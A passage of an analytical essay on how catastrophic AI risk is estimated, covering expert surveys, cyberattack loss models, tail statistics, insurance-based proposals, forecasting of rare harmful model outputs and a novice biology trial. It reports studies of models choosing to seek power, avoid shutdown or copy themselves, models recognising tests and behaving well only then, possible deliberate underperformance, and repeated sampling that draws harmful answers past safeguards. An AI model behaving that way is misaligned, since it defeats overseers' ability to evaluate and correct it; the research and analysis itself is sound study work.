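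An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 600, which is more than the whole gap between the Delphi study and FRI's panel. Format has also affected experts' answers to other questions. In the first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers named the year by which AI would reach a milestone with a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. The two formats are logically equivalent, yet they produced different forecasts on every question, and the survey team averaged them.

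The Delphi study's format could also have raised its figures. An expert with no idea how bad a harm will be might spread the 100 points evenly over the five severity levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of doubt about an argument. Such doubt matters even more for extremely small probabilities, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out. Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. Few arguments about AI are good enough to support odds of one in millions.

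Some readers also misjudge odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving a figure in more than one format. FRI's 0.3% would then also appear as 3 in 1,000.

### What individuals mean by 10% or 25%

Statements by well-known people attract more attention than surveys and usually define the event less carefully. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. Mint reported that he meant scenarios that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse of AI. A year later, FRI described the statement as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Mint's report gives no timeframe, and most people could survive a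 destabilised society. Amodei had earlier given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction either.

In 2023, Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Carlsmith's estimate was for a much more specific outcome. In May 2022, he put the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. He had published a lower figure a year before.

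*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability that AI will cause "doom", from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader existential catastrophe. Such lists also include only people willing to give a number, so they leave out experts who consider the question unanswerable.

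### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They hold that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's intuition is not one. They consider three ways to support a probability and conclude that none of them works for this risk.

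An insurer can estimate how often drivers crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no such class. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to find some. One treats humans as an earlier case of a newly dominant species, using measures such as our share of land and of animal biomass. The estimates from this class alone run from less than one in ten billion to 50%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.014%. The paper reports this range openly, but its results support Narayanan and Kapoor's objection more than they answer it.

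Scientists can sometimes rely on theory when they have few past events to study. For example, they can use the laws of motion to calculate a large asteroid's path. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems and societies will develop.

That leaves judgement, which people could still trust if forecasters had shown skill at this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic events within a year or two, where probabilities are rarely tiny. For rare events, it is hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent disasters and another gives 1%. The chance that no disaster happens is 90% if the first is right and still 37% if the second is right. Common scoring rules hardly help. When an event does not happen, a rule based on squared error gives the two forecasters penalties of 0.000001 and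 0.0001, which are negligible next to their scores on ordinary questions.

As a substitute test, FRI asked participants in the 2022 tournament to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth on this test put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents best see less danger. That may be so, but the test measures how well people know what others think, and someone with an unusual but correct view could know that others disagree.

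Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these numbers can establish whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. But officials without a published estimate still have to guess, so this doesn't mean policy can do without probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible. Better cyber defences and screening of orders for genetic material are good candidates, because they also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

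For other policies, a decision-maker can work out how low the probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose an invented programme costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by a tenth. If that chance is 2%, the programme saves 1.6 million lives on average, at about $31,000 each. At 0.12%, the cost per life is about $520,000, still far below the $10 million or more at which US agencies typically value preventing a death. At 1 in 30 million, it is nearly $19 billion. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters would not change this decision, but the gap between estimates given as percentages and estimates given as odds would.

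Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that with 800 million lives at stake, the calculation can justify almost any expense, and that "a tenth" is as much a guess as the probability. Measures that restrict research or concentrate control of AI in a few hands are harder to undo than spending and could create dangers of their own, so a government should want much better evidence for them than a panel's median estimate.

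Comparisons are probably the most useful results of these exercises. If experts overstate every probability threefold, their estimate of the proportion by which a safeguard reduces the risk stays the same. The same is true of the epidemic study's results on safeguards and FRI's comparison of slow and rapid progress, although experts could also be wrong about the effect itself. Changes over time are informative too, if the question and the forecasters stay the same. FRI's automated forecasts keep the same question, but the forecasters can change because the institute uses the four highest-scoring models available, one from each family. A rise in the forecast after a new release may therefore mean that the danger has grown, or only that the group now includes a model that gives higher probabilities.

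## How can extreme losses be modelled without a record of disasters?

A risk model splits the question of how likely a disaster is into smaller questions, some of which have data, and calculates an answer from them. In a survey, by contrast, experts estimate the probability of the disaster directly. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used risk models, and AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice could use them to make the required estimates of probability and severity. Experts still have to use their judgement to estimate whatever has no data.

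### From four factors to a yearly loss

For deliberate attacks, analysts start with a scenario that specifies who attacks whom, and how. They then estimate four factors:

- the number of actors who would try;
- the number of attempts each makes in a year;
- the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- the damage from each success.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected loss per year. To find out how much AI adds to this loss, analysts estimate the factors twice, first assuming that attackers have no useful AI and then assuming that they do.

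An attack often succeeds only if several steps all work, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase its chance of success. If an attack has five steps and each works 70% of the time, given that the previous ones have worked, the attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, nearly twice as often.

Nobody knows the factors exactly, so analysts give each a distribution instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of yearly losses, which shows the average, the median and the chance of exceeding any given amount.

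### When the tail matters as much as AI

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyberattack four times a year and that 2% of attempts succeed, which gives four successful attacks a year. The damage from each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. The median is $10 million and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2, so about two-thirds of successful attacks cost between $1.4 million and $74 million.

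Each successful attack has a 1% chance of costing more than $1.05 billion. With four successful attacks a year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 4%. If AI lets each group make eight attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, there are twelve successful attacks a year, and the chance rises to about 11%.

If AI has no effect but the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 2, the median attack still costs $10 million and there are still four attacks a year, but the chance of a loss above $1.05 billion in a year is about 12%.

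| Case | Successful attacks a year | Log standard deviation | Yearly chance of a loss above $1.05 billion | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 4% | $300 million |
| AI triples the successes | 12 | 2 | 11% | $890 million |
| Wider tail, no AI | 4 | 2.5 | 12% | $910 million |
| Both changes | 12 | 2.5 | 32% | $2.7 billion |

An assumption about the tail can therefore matter as much as the entire modelled effect of AI, and it is hard to check. With records of only ten attacks, an estimate of the standard deviation would typically be off by around 0.5, which is as large as the difference between the two tails' standard deviations.

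The comparison between the worlds with and without AI is more reliable, because tripling the number of successful attacks nearly triples the chance of a very large loss, whichever tail the analyst assumes. This holds only if AI does not change the damage per attack. If AI also helps criminals reach larger targets, it could widen the tail, and the chance would then be eight times as high as without AI.

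### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarise the tail of a loss distribution with two figures. Value at risk is the loss that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. In the example, the 99% value at risk for one successful attack is $1.05 billion. Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond that level, here the worst 1% of cases, and is about $2.7 billion.

Value at risk does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. In the invented accident from the first section, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people, the 99% value at risk is 10,000 deaths. It would still be 10,000 if the worst outcome killed everyone on Earth. The expected shortfall is about 10 million deaths and would rise with the size of the worst outcome. Expected shortfall is therefore the better measure for catastrophes, but it depends most on the part of the distribution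 with the least data. Increasing the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5 in the cyberattack example raises the value at risk from $1.05 billion to $3.4 billion, and the expected shortfall from $2.7 billion to about $13 billion.

The problem is worse when the tail follows a power law, in which the chance of a loss above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵃ. A smaller exponent *a* means a fatter tail. Expected shortfall is then *a*/(*a* − 1) times the value at risk:

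- with an exponent of 2, it is twice the value at risk;
- with 1.5, it is three times;
- with 1.1, it is eleven times;
- with 1 or less, the average is infinite and expected shortfall has no finite value.

Suppose the true exponent is 1.2 and an analyst has records of 50 very large losses, far more than anyone has for AI. The analyst's estimate would usually fall between about 0.9 and 1.5. With an exponent of 1.5, expected shortfall is about three times the value at risk, and with 0.9 it is infinite. Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, so the analyst can cut off the tail at a maximum loss, but the result then depends mostly on the maximum chosen. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it only calculates the result of the same assumption more precisely.

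Estimates of value at risk are more stable, because they don't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. But they too become unstable when the confidence level is so high that few or no recorded losses exceed the value at risk. With 100 records, an analyst can base the 99% estimate on only one loss and has to rely on a fitted curve for the 99.9% estimate.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

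*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-factor method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team, led by SaferAI, describes the general approach in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

To model the world without useful AI, the team relied on figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. A specialist then reviewed each scenario. The figures have large gaps because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks.

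No data connect an AI system's test scores to the damage criminals do with it, so the team asked experts. It used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts estimated each factor for attackers whose AI could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

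The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. They gave their estimates twice, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

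In each run of the simulation, the computer picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that person's answers. This keeps an expert's pessimistic answers about different factors together, so the final distribution shows the full disagreement between experts.

In the models, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised them much further. OpenAI now believes that Astra has Critical cyber capability, so the figures for this stronger AI are probably more relevant today. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

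Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because Claude predicted that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Claude also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. In the invented example, reducing the standard deviation from 2.5 to 2 cuts the average loss by two-thirds. Some of the apparent benefit to defenders may therefore come from how Claude filled in the ranges.

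The human experts and Claude answered the same questions about ransomware against small companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The human experts also disagreed with one another mainly about quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

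The average of the human distribution was above its 75th percentile, which suggests a heavy tail. The average in the invented example is also above the 75th percentile, since an attack costs $74 million on average but three-quarters of attacks cost less than $39 million. The tail of the human distribution also got heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while Claude's showed no clear pattern. This is a serious weakness in using a language model as a cheap substitute for experts, because its estimates don't seem to reflect the growing uncertainty about the most capable systems.

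Some human answers were odd as well. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, and seems to have overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and the hardest task.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recognise that their models handle extreme losses poorly. Their distributions show how unsure experts are about the average yearly loss, and do not give the chance of an exceptionally bad year. When estimating average damage, an expert would have to rely on intuition to account for rare disasters, which few people can do well. The team suggests modelling those disasters separately and telling decision-makers how likely losses are to exceed a given amount.

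The models also make three simplifications that could change the totals a lot. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond with better protection, which probably makes the estimated losses too high. But they exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Pricing events that have never happened

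The procedure that Carpenter and colleagues call dark speculation is meant to reduce the problem of missing scenarios by regularly adding new ones. It alternates between inventing catastrophes and pricing them:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the people and AI systems involved and the order of events. Ideally, the story has a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster.
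2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with those for events that have really happened, publish the result and commission another story.

An event's contribution to the expected yearly loss is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average damage. A catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $100 billion adds $500 million a year. An analyst who works from past events would leave this out unless they happened to think of it. If there is a 20% chance that they think of it, their estimate will be $400 million too low on average. The paper's formula for this error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where π is the chance that the analyst thinks of the event, λ is its yearly frequency and ξ is its average damage.

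This result is nearly true by definition, because if the underwriters' figures are right on average, ignoring them must make the estimate worse. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the figures, but mostly assume that the errors cancel out. Underwriters who price hypothetical catastrophes could all be wrong in the same direction for decades, because they don't have new claims each year to correct them, as fire underwriters do.

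Carpenter and colleagues also discuss the risk that overly anxious underwriters will overestimate a catastrophe so much that a regulator bans a useful technology. Their main protection is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. This is sensible, because someone who has spent a month on a vivid story is likely to misjudge its probability. Separation would help less if both groups had taken their ideas about AI from the same books and news reports.

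The mathematics also assumes that the average damage from a catastrophe is finite, which excludes power-law tails with an exponent of 1 or less. It covers only sudden events, so the total leaves out harm that builds up slowly.

The paper's method does not estimate the risk from events that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues leave this risk out of their comparison because no analyst could know it. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate it, whereas someone who has never tried might assume that it is very large.

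One rough check would be to count how often a new story describes a new kind of event. If 15 of the last 20 did, the list is far from complete. If only one did, the writers have covered most of what they can imagine, though that may be much less than what could happen.

A story can be useful even if nobody trusts the price underwriters put on it. If it includes a point where better screening or monitoring would have prevented the disaster, a government can consider that measure straight away. This may well be the strongest argument for the procedure, because it doesn't depend on the underwriters being right.

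### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme in which insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and now asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

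*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government set up an equivalent for AI catastrophes. The terrorism scenarios are already moving in that direction. This year's combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier case modelled an attack on nuclear power plants, with total losses of more than $240 billion.

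The proposal's main argument is that insurers already know how to estimate many of the losses an AI catastrophe would cause. A week without cloud services costs a hospital or a factory about the same whether a person or an AI system planned the attack. The Treasury can also reach far more insurers than a private exercise does. An estimated 700 or more took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the 2023 scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the insurance market. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

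The three accept that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, so an exercise large enough to cover them might be very different from today's exercises. They reply that in late 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too, and that only a trial can show whether the method works for AI.

A trial at that price seems worthwhile, but the exercise has a narrower purpose than a full risk assessment. Insurers estimate what they and the government would pay on insurance policies, so their estimates leave out uninsured losses. This omission matters far more for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity than for a damaged port. Trout (2024), who proposed compulsory government insurance for AI developers, recognised a similar limit. Such insurance normally makes financial sense because the government would otherwise have to pay after a disaster, but no government could pay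 for an existential one.

The essay also claims that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to implausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise can't do that in its present form, because it doesn't require insurers to estimate how likely an attack is. An estimate of $240 billion without a probability could just as easily make people more afraid. An AI version would also need estimates of likelihood, and insurers have much less expertise in those.

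CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends first collecting real data in a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. This would help insurers price common losses and could improve estimates of how often attacks succeed. But most entries would be small incidents, so an analyst would still have to make an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution to estimate catastrophic losses from them.

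Another proposal, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would use catastrophe bonds. Investors in such a bond receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they accept an extra 3% a year, they presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below about 3%. The extra interest would therefore give the public a rough upper limit on the probability that investors assign to the disaster. The bonds would work only for disasters after which financial markets still function, so they could not be used to estimate the risk of human extinction.

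### Forecasting rare model behaviour from small tests

Developers have no record of AI catastrophes, but they can produce almost unlimited data on how their models respond to requests. A test might include a thousand requests, while people send a widely used model billions a day. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, testers will probably never see one, but a model that receives a million requests a day will produce one a day on average.

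In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value statistics to predict such answers before they appear. This branch of statistics deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, assumed the Gumbel pattern.

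The researchers first estimated how likely each test request was to produce the harmful behaviour, even if the behaviour never appeared in the test. They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fitted a line for how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) among 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000 requests, so a tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹, or 10%, among 100,000.

 

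The main experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and several now outdated Claude models. From tests with 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. That method did worse because ordinary requests are little help in predicting the most dangerous ones.

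The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. That is accurate enough to predict whether a request will regularly get a harmful answer, but less reassuring for very rare answers, where a large relative error could be the difference between one case a year and several a day.

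Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere when given different instructions about its role. The average error in these tests was five percentage points, compared with twelve for the simpler method. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

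The researchers never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the test, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked, and a small error in the slope of the line produces a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. They also assumed that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

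Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found evidence that this assumption matters. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

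Ten thousand tries per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers developed a method that needs fewer. They altered the model to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 10% of the time and the original would give it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

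Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor to the cyber models for the chance that an attacker gets past an AI system's safeguards. Repeated sampling could help estimate that chance, at least for attackers who don't adapt. Developers have no comparable way to sample the damage from a successful attack, and that damage is the factor most likely to have a fat tail.

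## How does the available evidence decide which scenarios get attention?

Researchers publish most about the things they can test, and the people who write assessments summarise what researchers have published. Developers can put the same request to a model thousands of times and count the harmful answers, but nobody can rerun a country's politics to see how often AI helps one group take control of it. An assessment can therefore give many pages to one scenario because it is easy to study and leave out another because nobody knows how to study it.

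### What three recent documents cover

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks chapter of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* into eight sections, and the lengths of these sections, taken from the contents list, allow a rough check. The table gives the number of pages from the start of each section to the start of the next. Each figure is accurate to about a page and leaves out discussion of the subject elsewhere in the report. The last column is a rough judgement of how much tests on a single model can reveal about the danger.

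| Subject | Pages | What tests on one model can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 | Some of it |
| Influence and manipulation | 7 | Some of it |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | Much of it |
| Biological and chemical risks | 7 | Some of it |
| Human autonomy | 7 | Little |
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 | Some of it |
| Reliability | 5 | Much of it |
| Labour market | 5 | Little |
| Concentration of power | No section | Little |
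| Failures that spread across systems | No section | Little |

About three-quarters of the pages (39 of 51) cover subjects that researchers can study at least partly by testing a single model. But the longest section is on loss of control, where the evidence is thinner than for cyberattacks, so testability can't be the only reason a subject gets space. Severity presumably matters too. The section's focus on AI systems that actively undermine control also suits laboratory study, because it would be much harder to simulate people gradually handing over decisions.

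The eight sections are all of similar length, so the most important decision is whether a subject gets one. Concentration of power does not, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it in his foreword among the challenges that the edition reviews. The experts in the Delphi study would probably have given it a section, since Saeri and colleagues found that they ranked power centralisation and competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks. Competitive dynamics has no section either, while weapons and cyberattacks, also in the top five, have two sections and 14 pages.

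The edition focuses more narrowly on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which favours dangers that grow as a single model becomes more capable. Concentration of power arguably depends at least as much on who owns the models and what the law allows those owners to do.

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents. He says such issues do not get the attention they deserve "from the media and people in general". He was talking about public attention, not expert reports, but the report he chairs has much the same gap.

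The second document is the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. In its risk assessment chapter, the Singapore AI Safety Institute gives about three pages to evaluating AI systems, two to predicting their wider effects and one to assessing loss of control. The document lists research priorities, so a short section may only mean that researchers have few proposals. Ziosi and colleagues warn that where their own list of open problems is short, the area may be too poorly understood for anyone to state its problems clearly.

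Anthropic's 186-page August risk report, the third document, covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Concentration of power is not one of them, but it is part of why Anthropic worries about automated research. In the July version of its safety policy, Anthropic says that very fast research could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where this could happen, alongside AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Anthropic is unusually open here that ease of testing helps decide what it evaluates.

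The same policy recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on using its most powerful models. These controls directly address one way that AI could concentrate power, but no test of a model can show whether a company's board and staff would enforce them against the chief executive.

### Why cyberattacks are missing from Anthropic's list

Ease of testing is not the only thing that decides which scenarios get attention. Cyberattacks are among the easiest dangers to test, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, yet Anthropic's report leaves them out. Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands Anthropic's argument to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

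The argument is consistent with Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, which is more demanding than OpenAI's. To get attention, a scenario therefore has to be both testable and severe enough to meet the company's definition, and the severity required varies by company.

The phrase "on their own" is the weak point, because an assessment that rates threats one at a time will tend to underrate any threat that causes harm mainly by making others possible. For example, an intruder who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it for something worse, and Anthropic's policy calls for strong protection against such theft. Mowshowitz points out that the failures at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face attack also corrupted part of the company's training process and thereby, in effect, some of its safety research. Neither a cyber test nor a misalignment test on one model would have covered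 the whole sequence.

### Tests that models outgrow

Having many tests doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Developers often rule out a danger by testing a model on an easy version of a dangerous task. If the model fails, it presumably can't manage the dangerous version. Once models pass the easy version, the test can no longer show whether they can do the dangerous one.

A test that has become too easy for models also makes it hard to tell them apart. On a test with 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 97% will score 99 or 100 about a fifth of the time, so a score of 99 hardly distinguishes it from a much better model.

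As Axios reported in August, this problem made Anthropic less confident in its assessment of Model 2. The remaining measures differed on how far the model had advanced. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of ordinary progress. On the test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it beat Mythos Preview by eight percentage points and Mythos 5 by more. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not train it in a wide range of general skills.

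Developers can write harder tests, but those take time and go out of date too. Anthropic now says in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is probably realistic, but it means readers have to trust the company's judgement on questions that a published test score could once have answered.

### Tests that models recognise

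Harder tests may not solve the separate problem of evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They conclude that developers could release a model without detecting its dangerous capabilities.

Evaluation awareness should weaken tests of a model's conduct more than tests of its skill. A model can hide a tendency to misbehave just by behaving well when a situation looks like a test, but to hide an ability it has to fail on purpose, convincingly and on many different tasks.

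Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Mowshowitz points out that misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that it is not being trained or tested. A developer should then expect even a dangerous model to produce a thousand clean test results. He sees more value in properly monitored use inside the company, where the tasks are real. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendations on misalignment, but won't guarantee it because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

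### A laboratory trial with novices

Even an accurate result on a good test may not show how much harm a model could do. A model that beats most experts at virology troubleshooting may still be little help to a beginner doing the lab work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with people in a real laboratory.

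Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each one.

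The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even this was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is wide enough that AI could slightly reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged, or more than double it.

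A journalist could use the same paper to report either that AI gave novices no significant help or that it made them about 40% more likely to succeed. Both statements are defensible, but they would mislead readers about later models.

The reassuring interpretation is too strong because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and superforecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI also got further than the others at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so more of them might have finished with more time. They were not expert users of AI, since they had four hours of training and 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating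 their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The alarming version also has problems. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or set anything up. They did each task separately, and some tasks were easier than the real work, so success in the trial would not show that someone could do the whole job alone. The models often made mistakes on the more technical questions, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, confidence in AI's usefulness fell among participants who had access to AI and rose among those who did not.

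The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner. Newer models might have closed much of that gap or very little of it, and the only way to find out is to repeat the trial with them.

### When is "nobody has seen it" evidence?

A study that finds no effect, like a passed safety test, is strong evidence against an effect only if it would probably have detected one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this precisely.

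Suppose that before the trial someone thought two possibilities were equally likely. Either AI doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or it makes no difference. If AI doubles the odds, the trial had a 64% chance of missing the effect. If AI makes no difference, the chance of a non-significant result was about 95%. The probability that AI doubles the odds, given the result, is therefore:

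0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) = 40%

The trial lowers this person's belief from 50% to 40%. The next table repeats the calculation for studies with other chances of detecting an effect. It uses only the fact that the result was not significant.

| Study | Chance of detecting a real effect | Belief in the effect after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0% | 50% |
| The trial, for a doubling of the odds | 36% | 40% |
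| The trial, for a tripling of the odds | 73% | 22% |
| A trial as strong as the planned one | 90% | 10% |

The first row applies to most of the scenarios that reports leave out. Nobody has a test that would reveal a slow loss of human control at an early stage, so the lack of test results should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of how likely it is.

A long record without accidents can also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Engineers discounted safety warnings partly because of those successes. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

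### Acting before the evidence is complete

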